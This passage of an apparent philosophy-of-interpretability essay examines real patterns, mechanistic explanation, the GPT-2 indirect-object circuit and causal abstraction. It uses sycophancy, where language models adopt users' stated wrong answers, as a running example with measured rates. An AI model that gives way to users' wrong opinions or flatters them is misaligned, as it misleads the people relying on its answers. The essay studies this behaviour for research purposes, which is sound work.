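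We can use Haugeland's point about standards without accepting his wider view. If a researcher counts every reply that agrees with the user as sycophantic, a model is sycophantic when it confirms that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The word begins to pick out a pattern when some agreements don't count as sycophantic. The standard for sycophantic agreement is the answer the model gives when the question doesn't include the user's opinion.

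In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen defines a pattern as a set of identification conditions together with a tolerance for noise or error. She requires that checking for the pattern give a definite yes or no in at least some cases. Changing either the conditions or the tolerance changes which cases are instances. On this definition, compressibility is a symptom of a pattern rather than what makes something a pattern. Something might recur and be identifiable each time, as a fingerprint is, even if it had no shorter description.

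This definition is broad enough to count every third car to pass a junction as a pattern, along with everything grue. Andersen replies that a definition need not exclude bad examples, just as the rules of chess need not stop a player from losing on purpose. Useless patterns fail when someone tries to work with them. She gives two norms for working with patterns. The first, cohesion, is that the patterns recognised in one field should support inferences to one another, as predator and prey numbers do in ecology. The second, coherence, is that researchers should be able to trace connections between the patterns of different fields. By these norms, sycophancy would have a stronger claim to be more than a label if it fitted with other measured patterns, such as a preference for agreement among the people who rate a model's replies. Andersen's norms are much less exact than a count of bits, but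 they bear on projectibility, which the count leaves out.

### Whether any pattern is unreal

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, denies that compression, projectibility or anything else separates real patterns from bogus ones. He starts from the fact that any data set E equals A + R, where A is any pattern of the right length and R is the remainder. Scientists routinely split data this way. In measurements of sea-surface height, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind. When they treat one of these patterns as A, the others are part of the noise, R.

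He rejects projectibility as a test of whether a pattern is real, arguing that a pattern found in one data set is always present in the next at some level of noise. If the noise has risen, we have learned the new level, and calling the pattern unreal for that reason would make its reality depend on an arbitrary threshold. He also rejects compression as a test. He imagines keeping the cause of a real pattern fixed while rearranging everything else that affects the data. With enough interference, a bogus pattern would compress the new data better, though the real one would still be there. He concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes the whole data set and so something in the world must cause every component of it.

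In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross had tried to prevent this outcome by adding a condition to projectibility and compression. Roughly, a pattern is not real if a real pattern that is simpler to compute already yields its predictions. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any data set, and that there is no reason to think the world contains so few. The sea-level example supports him on this point, since rotation and tides each leave a pattern in the same measurements.

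His main conclusion is harder to accept. The inference from the whole to every component fails when the components are picked arbitrarily. A bill of £10 equals £1,000 minus £990, but it does not follow that anyone was charged £1,000. Similarly, one can add a random string to a model's outputs and subtract it again in the remainder, but no part of the model need correspond to the string. Not every noise threshold is arbitrary, either. If yes/no answers are evenly split, a rule that errs half the time carries no information about them, whatever anyone's interests are, so Dennett's bettors would make no money from it.

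McAllister's argument about interference shows that a pattern can compress one set of outputs and not another while its cause stays the same. This is the right result for the upper link. On some kinds of prompt, other influences may overwhelm a model's tendency to agree, so that the tendency explains few of the outputs. Failure to compress one test set therefore does not prove that the model lacks the tendency.

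### Grammar as a real pattern

Linguists and philosophers have recently argued over a related case, the grammatical structure that linguists describe and language models appear to follow. Futrell and Mahowald used Dennett's idea in an article on what language models can contribute to linguistics, and replied to 25 commentaries on that article in a 2026 paper. They hold that linguistic theory is a good high-level account of linguistic behaviour, and real in that sense, even where nobody knows how it relates to the underlying mechanisms. A rule of grammar need not correspond to any one circuit in a brain or a network.

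Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman objected that this may get Dennett backwards, and also asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They draw a comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under one simple rule based on how many of their eight neighbours are on. The rule produces shapes such as the "glider", five cells that reappear one step along the diagonal every four rounds. The bottom level is simple and the patterns above it are complex, whereas Futrell and Mahowald see language as a messy underlying reality with a tidy theory on top. They answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, yet beliefs are useful for predicting what people do.

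The reply represents Dennett's view fairly. He rejected the demand that a pattern in behaviour must also appear, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain, and he allowed that order in behaviour could be the statistical effect of many small causes. So even if researchers failed to find a rule of grammar inside a network, the rule could still be a real pattern in its outputs.

Raphaël Millière sympathised with the real-patterns view but thought that Futrell and Mahowald might be understating the value of interpretability, which could test in detail which algorithms a model learns. They agree that this work matters but are less hopeful that it will give clear answers. Interventions can support claims such as one by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), that a model processes several kinds of filler–gap sentence through shared structure. In these sentences, a word near the front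 belongs to a gap further on, as "what" does in "What did she buy?" But Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly expressive interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

Shared structure of this kind would bear on projectibility. If the same components handle both questions and relative clauses, we have more reason to expect a regularity found in questions to hold for relative clauses. We could support the same expectation from outputs alone, but only by testing more sentences. Interpretability can therefore add evidence about how far a pattern extends, even if the pattern is real without that evidence.

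### Sycophancy by the same criteria

Researchers usually measure sycophantic agreement by attaching a wrong opinion to a question and counting how often the model adopts it. Pandey's rates of 3.5% to 39%, quoted earlier, were measured this way. As with GPT-4's cipher failures, researchers have to subtract the cases that would have happened anyway, which here are the wrong answers the model also gives when the question is asked without the opinion. The questions that Chen and colleagues selected can't show how common sycophancy is, because the model gave way on every one.

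Even at Gemma-2-2B's rate of 28%, the sycophancy pattern can compress a record of the model's behaviour if the record includes which answer the model gave. If the record shows only whether the model agreed or refused, the pattern does no better than "usually holds firm". Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 four-option questions when asked plainly. When a user names a wrong option each time, the model adopts the user's answer in 280 cases and answers correctly in the other 720. Someone who knows the questions, the correct answers and the user's opinions, but has no concept of sycophancy, could describe the outputs as "correct, with exceptions". Marking the 280 exceptions takes about 855 bits, and specifying which of the three wrong options the model chose in each takes another 444, for a total of 1,299. The rule "when it is wrong, it gives the user's answer" makes the 444 bits unnecessary.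 If stating the rule takes 100 bits, the total falls to 955.

A pattern that holds in a minority of cases can still pass Dennett's test. With 1,000 questions and the 3.5% rate, there would be only 35 exceptions, and the rule would save about 55 bits, fewer than it takes to state. With 10,000 questions, it would save about 555 bits, more than it takes to state. We may therefore need a large test to distinguish a rare form of sycophancy from scattered errors.

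Projectibility is the greater difficulty, because it is unclear how far a pattern extends beyond the cases observed. The rate for one model is a poor guide to the rate for another, even a close relative, as Pandey found with two Llama models that share a base. A claim about "chat models" in general therefore needs evidence from many models. Even a claim about one model needs to be tested on prompts unlike those that suggested it, with different subjects and wordings and with opinions that are correct.

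A high rate of one form of sycophancy also doesn't justify a prediction about another. A model might praise bad poems and still correct its users' geography. Measuring both praise and agreement in the same set of models would show whether the models that flatter most also give way most. A comparison within a single model would show whether it gives way to the same users it flatters. Chen and colleagues found partly different heads for "Are you sure?" and for a stated opinion, which is one reason not to assume that the forms occur together. "This model tends to adopt wrong answers that users state" is therefore a safer explanation of the Sydney reply than "this model is sycophantic".

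### Conditions for the middle of a chain

A pattern that is to connect a mechanism to an output has to satisfy more than Dennett's criterion.

1. Its identification conditions and its tolerance for exceptions must be explicit enough for an output to fail to qualify. For sycophantic agreement this means knowing the model's answer to the plain question.
2. Citing it must shorten the description of the outputs, after payment for the rule and its exceptions, compared with the best description that leaves it out.
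3. It must predict better than chance on inputs that played no part in finding it, within a stated range of models and prompts. The output under discussion must fall inside that range.
4. It must imply how the output would have differed if the relevant part of the input had been different, and experiments that change the input must bear this out.
5. The upper and lower links must use the same pattern. If researchers find the heads that make a model adopt stated opinions, and someone then explains a piece of flattery by "sycophancy", the two links share a word and nothing connects them.

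## What makes parts of a network the mechanism of a pattern

Even a well-established pattern doesn't show what in the network produces it, so the lower link has to explain that. Its idea of explanation comes from philosophers of science who, from the 1990s onwards, proposed mechanisms as an alternative to Hempel's account of explanation by laws.

### Parts, activities and organisation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several definitions of a mechanism. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a set-up to an end state. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. A later, minimal definition requires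 only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon, without requiring regularity or a function. On that definition even a single event can have a mechanism, so both the Sydney reply and the tendency to agree can have one.

For Hempel, an explanation was an argument of a certain logical form, whatever its subject, whereas a mechanistic explanation depends on what is inside the system. The generalisation "Planets with more carbon dioxide in their atmospheres are warmer" covers the Earth's warming. The mechanism is that sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth radiates the energy back as infrared, and carbon dioxide absorbs it. This explains why the generalisation holds and suggests when it would fail. Cummins wanted this kind of analysis from psychologists. Williams and colleagues draw the same contrast for neural networks and add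 that if we know which parts are responsible for a regularity, we know how to change it.

A mechanism differs from an aggregate in how its parts are organised. The properties of an aggregate are just sums of its parts' properties. A model might agree with users because hundreds of attention heads each push the output slightly towards the user's answer, independently of one another. This agreement would have causes in the network, as in Dennett's case of order that arises from many small causes, but it would hardly have a mechanism in this sense.

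### Mutual manipulability

A car's paint is part of the car but not part of the mechanism that moves it. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* offers the mutual manipulability test for deciding whether a part belongs to a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the test as saying that a component doing X belongs to the mechanism of a system doing Y if three conditions hold.

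1. The component is part of the system.
2. An ideal intervention on X can change Y.
3. An ideal intervention on Y can change X.

Neuroscientists check the second condition by damaging or stimulating a brain region and measuring performance, and the third by setting someone a task and recording from the region. Interpretability researchers similarly check the second by ablating or patching a component to see whether the behaviour changes, and the third by varying the task and recording the component's activations. For sycophancy, that would mean ablating some heads and counting how often the model agrees with the user, then adding and removing the user's opinion and recording the same heads' activations.

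Each half rules out parts that the other would wrongly include. Stopping someone's heart stops them doing arithmetic, but giving them a sum to do doesn't change what the heart does in any way that affects the answer. Conversely, an activation might change whenever a user states an opinion and still have no effect on the reply.

Craver's test runs into a problem because it requires ideal interventions, a notion he took from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on one thing may affect a second thing only through the first. But a system's behaviour consists of what its parts do. A choir can't change its chord while every singer holds the same note, and the change in the altos' note is not an effect of the change in the chord. Any intervention on the chord is therefore also a direct intervention on some of the singers. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter concluded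 that, under Woodward's definition, Craver's test either finds no components or makes the relation between part and whole causal, which Craver had denied. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, summarises the charge as inconsistency, since the test uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is meant to be non-causal.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), replied that the critics had misunderstood what such experiments do. On their revised view, components lie causally between a system's input and its output. In a choir, for example, nobody intervenes on the chord as such. We either change the conductor's signal and listen to the altos, or silence the altos and listen from the back of the hall. Both experiments involve only ordinary causes and effects. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual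 Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had proposed a similar idea and accepted that it makes many relations between levels causal after all. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revised view keeps the spirit of the old one without its confusions.

The reply seems good enough for neural networks, because a behavioural pattern is already a relation between inputs and outputs. An experimenter "changes the behaviour" by changing the prompt, and the components lie between the prompt and the logits. But almost every component of a language model lies there. To count as part of the mechanism, a component should also respond to the relevant change in the prompt, and that same response should change the output. Patching can test both conditions at once if the replacement activation comes from a suitably altered prompt. Setting a component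 to zero can't test both, because there may be no prompt that has that effect on it.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known attempt to find the complete mechanism of a pattern in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. On average, the indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher.

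"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that GPT-2 small in effect finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. It attributes this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Causal abstraction offers a formal way to check whether a network matches such a procedure.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
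| Duplicate Token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Previous Token | word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" to that position |
| Induction | second "John" | attends to the word after the first "John" and so gives the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | final "to" | attends to the second "John" and steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
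| Name Mover | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | final "to" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | final "to" | moves "Mary" to the output if the Name Movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with what it would have been if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. They left the other heads unchanged. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input.

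The researchers also tested what each class of head does. The three Name Movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. When they simulated a Name Mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On strings of random tokens, the Duplicate Token Heads attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token whenever there was one. This is the second half of Craver's test, in which the experimenter changes the task and records what the part does.

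Another experiment showed that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. It fell less than 8% as much when the outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place. A list of important heads would not have revealed this aspect of the mechanism's organisation.

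To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's 26 heads recovered 87% of it. But they left the feed-forward blocks intact, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out every feed-forward block after the first layer. The 87% is therefore what the heads recover when the feed-forward blocks are working normally.

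Recovering a high share of the model's performance does not show that a circuit is complete, either. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits, and either is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one will still recover all of the performance. Wang and colleagues therefore also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when they removed the same heads from both. If M is the model, C the circuit, K a set of heads in the circuit and F the average logit difference, then |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head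 circuit, but matched the model less well when they removed heads at random or by class.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, which seem to be the clearest components of this mechanism because they write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to do the same job. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them Backup Name Movers. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backup behaviour is caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

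Path patching showed that the Name Movers contribute a great deal, but they come close to failing the first half of Craver's test if we apply it by ablation. Path patching changes what a head sends to the output while holding the other heads fixed, so it measures the head's direct contribution. Ablation lets later heads change in response, and they can make up for the loss. A small effect of ablation therefore doesn't show that a component contributed little before it was removed.

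Whether the backups belong to the mechanism depends on what we want to explain. They did little to produce "Mary" in an ordinary run, so an explanation of that output can leave most of them out. An explanation of why the model still prefers the right name after damage must include them. An explanation of the pattern may need to include them too, because they help to sustain it if the Name Movers sometimes fail on ordinary text and the backups make up for it. The knockout does not show whether that happens, because the researchers caused the failure themselves.

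*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because they counted a success whenever "Mary" was more probable than "John", even if a third word was more probable than both. They report an average probability of only 49% for the correct name. The choice of measure affects how many exceptions the mechanism has to account for.

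The circuit is also so well known that it is a doubtful test of new methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit, including the main classes of head and some of the head numbers, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An automated researcher built on such a model might appear to discover the circuit when it had only recalled the paper.

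### How a pattern guides the search and changes on the way

Kästner and Haueis (2019), in *Discovering Patterns*, describe discovering mechanisms as a form of pattern recognition. They take from Haugeland the idea that a pattern is both something an observer can recognise and an orderly arrangement of elements. People can recognise a wall without inspecting every brick. Similarly, scientists first characterise a phenomenon whose parts they don't yet know, then develop ways to track those parts. Kästner and Haueis add that the descriptions of both the mechanism and the phenomenon may change along the way.

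In the indirect-object case, for example, Wang and colleagues first described the pattern grammatically, as the model continuing with the indirect object. The parts they found respond to repetition, which suggested that the model would do worse if the indirect object, "Mary", occurred twice, as "John" already did. They therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

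"The model favours the name that has occurred only once" is therefore a better description than the original. The two descriptions agree on every sentence from the templates, but knowing the mechanism suggested where they might differ. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of sentences that distinguish them without knowing the circuit. The new description is also incomplete, because it makes no prediction when both names occur twice, yet the model still preferred the right name 77% of the time in those passages.

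Kästner and Haueis also discuss what researchers do with a result that doesn't fit. In 1959, Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod found that bacteria began making a protein sooner after receiving its gene than the accepted model allowed. Some biochemists wanted to keep the known parts and revise how fast they worked, while some molecular biologists correctly proposed a new part, messenger RNA. Wang and colleagues faced the same choice with the 5% drop. They could have concluded that the Name Movers mattered less than they had thought, or that other heads in the model could do the same job. They repeated path patching after the knockout and found the other heads.

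Williams and colleagues recommend guiding the search by systematically mapping edge cases and breakdowns in behaviour, because different procedures fail in different places. They also question whether a network has one true division into parts. For example, the number of features a sparse autoencoder returns depends on the experimenter's settings, and many researchers treat this as a fault because they assume there is a correct number. Kästner and Haueis take an intermediate position. They hold that the parts and their activities are real, but that the boundaries of the whole mechanism depend on the research that investigates it.

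In GPT-2 small, the boundary of the mechanism Wang and colleagues found depends on the question they asked. They measured the difference between the model's scores for two names, and the sentences they used for averaging also called for a name at the end. Their 26 heads therefore help to explain why the model favours "Mary" over "John", but not why it expects a name at all. Someone asking the second question would probably draw the boundary elsewhere, without contradicting their findings.

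### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare the claims researchers make about networks with the evidence for them. They use Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of causal questions, described in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

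Correlational evidence, such as probing results, comes from running a model and recording what happens. It supports only the claim that a property can be decoded from the activations. Joshi and colleagues cite BERT, an early Google language model, as an example. Probes could decode parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but its predictions barely got worse when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes use.

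Interventional evidence comes from changing something and measuring the effect over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues take one of the Name Movers as an example. If patching this head changes the model's answers, we can say that intervening on it changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. We cannot conclude that the head is the mechanism, since other paths may exist, or that the result holds for every prompt of the same kind. Similarly, finding a circuit that produces a behaviour does not show that no other circuit would. The lower link most needs interventional evidence because it concerns a tendency over many prompts, but this evidence supports claims about "a mechanism" more readily than claims about "the mechanism".

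Researchers often go further in what they write. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The figure was 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery. These figures are rough because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately with each other. The study also measured how a reader might interpret the wording, not what the researchers believed.

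A counterfactual claim is about what a model would have produced on a particular prompt, given what it did produce, if some activation had been different. Pearl points out that we can't take patients who have had a drug and rerun the experiment without it. Joshi and colleagues think that current methods mostly can't verify counterfactual claims about language models either, because these claims require a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes.

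That seems too pessimistic for some claims about a single run. A patient's past can't be rerun, but anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again, change one activation and compute the new logits exactly. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, as the backup heads show. If the later heads can respond to the loss of the Name Movers' contribution, the knockout results suggest that GPT-2 small would usually still have preferred "Mary". If we hold the later heads' outputs at their values from the original run, "Mary" loses the Name Movers' contribution and nothing replaces it. A claim that the Name Movers made the difference to one output is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

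## Matching a high-level account to a network with causal abstraction

Many procedures would give the same answers as the three-step one that Wang and colleagues attribute to GPT-2 small, so the network's outputs alone can't show that it follows those three steps. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. A simple causal model abstracts a detailed one if interventions on the simple model predict the effects of matching interventions on the detailed model.

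The same standard could apply to sycophancy. Suppose someone proposes that a chat model handles the Sydney prompt with three internal variables: its own answer (Canberra), the user's answer (Sydney) and whether to give way. The model outputs the user's answer if the third variable is "yes" and its own answer otherwise. This account fits either reply if we set the third variable after seeing the reply. To test the account, we would have to find the activations that correspond to each variable. We could then replace the activations for the user's answer with those from a prompt in which the user said Melbourne, and see whether the model outputs Melbourne.

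### Causal models and exact transformations

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables and a set of mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. A variable without parents has a constant value and serves as an input. If there are no loops, we can work out every value in order, starting from the inputs. Run(M) is the complete list of values this produces for a model M.

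The main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

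A simple model of the task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 if not, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer, C, is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂ and 0 (no) if not.

The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we hold B₂ at 1, for example, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect it. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable takes on another input. Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and the source input is (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. The answer is no for both. If we run the model on the base input but give B₁ its value from the source, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the answer becomes yes. Neither input gives that answer, so the intervention can't have just copied the source's final answer. Activation patching applies the same operation to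 a network.

To compare a detailed model L, such as a network, with a high-level model H, we need two maps. The map τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the high-level model under it. Both sides must give the same state. The high-level model then correctly predicts what would have happened under those interventions as well as what did happen. Every high-level state and intervention must also have a counterpart in the network.

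### The same/different network

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and a rule for computing its value from that group. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built network for the same/different task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

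The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). At most one of the first two neurons is above zero, and their sum is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Call this a, and let b be the corresponding difference between x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer then holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output layer multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, so the output is

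ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. B₁ corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, and B₂ to the other two. Each is 1 if its two neurons are equal. C corresponds to the output. The second hidden layer has no high-level counterpart.

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
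| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1), with B₁ from (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

The last row shows the same interchange intervention on the network. We run the network on the base input, set the first two neurons of the first hidden layer to their values from the source input, and then compute the later layers. The answer changes from no to yes, as the high-level model predicts. The minus signs in the output layer are essential because with +0.99, the network would compute 1.98 when both pairs differ and wrongly answer no.

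The match only has to cover states that some input can produce. If we set the first two neurons to 5 each, the rule for B₁ would count the pair as matching because the neurons are equal, but the later layers would respond as if the pair differed by 10. No input produces this state, so the definition lets us leave the rule undefined there.

The match also depends on the range of inputs. It is exact for inputs of 0 and 1, but can fail for other numbers, which the network also accepts. Suppose x₁ and x₂ differ by 1,000 while x₃ and x₄ differ by 1. Both pairs differ, so the output should be yes, but the network computes 999 − 0.99 × 1,001 = 8.01 and outputs no. It outputs yes if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller one. Tests using only differences of similar size would not reveal this, although anyone can derive it from the weights.

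The rule about 199 fits every output, whereas "it checks whether the pairs match and compares the results" mispredicts some. But if we prefer the second account, we can call the answer in the 1,000-and-1 case a mistake. Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice in general terms. Their theory strictly implies that a network implements the model that fits its errors too. They allow that a simpler model with some exceptions may explain more, and they suspect that we can say a network misrepresents its input only if we sometimes prefer such a model.

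### Translations and rotations

A constructive abstraction groups the network's variables as they are. Geiger and colleagues also allow a translation before the grouping, which is a one-to-one recoding of the variables. For example, a second circuit for the same task has variables D₁ and D₂ in place of B₁ and B₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches. But B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, so we can recode D₁ and D₂ as B₁ and B₂ without losing information, which gives exactly the original circuit.

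This recoding makes some interventions more complicated. To set B₁ to 1, we would have to fix D₁ at 1 and replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that only compares A₃ with A₄.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as abstraction under translation, meaning that a system implements a computational model if the model is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. The definition doesn't specify which translations to permit. If we permit recodings like the one above, the second circuit implements the first. Many people would deny that it does, because it never separately computes whether the second pair matches.

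Individual neurons in trained networks rarely represent just one variable, so we usually need to translate between neurons and variables. Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in two neurons as p − q and p + q. The neurons hold (1, 1) on the base input, where p = 1 and q = 0, and (−1, 1) on the source input, where p = 0 and q = 1. An interchange intervention on p should give p = 0 and q = 0, which is (0, 0). But replacing the first neuron gives (−1, 1), which is the whole source state, and replacing the second changes nothing. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate depends only on p and the other only on q. We can then replace the coordinate for p and rotate back to get (0, 0).

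This problem arose in a network trained on the same/different task. Geiger and colleagues report that no direct grouping of its neurons matched the high-level circuit, but rotating the activations in a hidden layer was enough to produce a match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some dimensions set aside for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

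1. Choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to work out what answer each interchange intervention should produce.
3. Run the network on the base input and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the coordinates for the chosen variable with their values from the source input, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
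4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network becomes more likely to give the predicted answers, and repeat.

In the original version, researchers had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) changed the search so that it learns this number too.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on fresh pairs of inputs after which the network's most probable answer matches the high-level model's prediction. With two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%. In the experiments that introduced the method, the researchers found perfect matches for a variable that recorded equality and another that recorded lexical entailment, the relation in which one word's meaning implies another's. They could break the entailment variable down into representations of the individual words, but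 couldn't do the same with the equality variable. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show whether the network builds it from simpler ones.

The search also risks circularity because it adjusts the rotation until the network gives the answers that the high-level model predicts. The map between the two may therefore perform some of the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

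### Triviality, from Putnam to a theorem

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a more extreme form of this problem. They argued that, on a loose notion of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Suppose a rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, and a program goes through states 1, 2, 1 and 3. If we label the rock's first four states "1", "2", "1" and "3", the rock has "run" the program. In reply, David Chalmers set two conditions for implementation, which causal abstraction also imposes. The parts of the system must match the parts of the computation, and they must have the right causal relations, including in circumstances that never arose.

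Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that these demands are not enough if we allow every translation. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs could be written out in a list, even an endless one, as all finite pieces of text could.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
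3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough to assign a neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order and with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's.

Under these assumptions, some translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The guarantee covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, the kind experimenters use.

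The proof constructs the translation to fit the algorithm. The listed inputs produce only a small part of the activation vectors possible in a layer. Sutter and colleagues recode these vectors so that each coordinate alone contains all the information in the vector, which lets them read every variable of the algorithm from its own coordinate. An interchange intervention then mixes coordinates from different inputs and usually gives a combination that no input produces. The translation may send this combination back to any unused activation vector, so they choose one from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm prescribes. In effect, the prescribed answer for every possible intervention is built into the translation.

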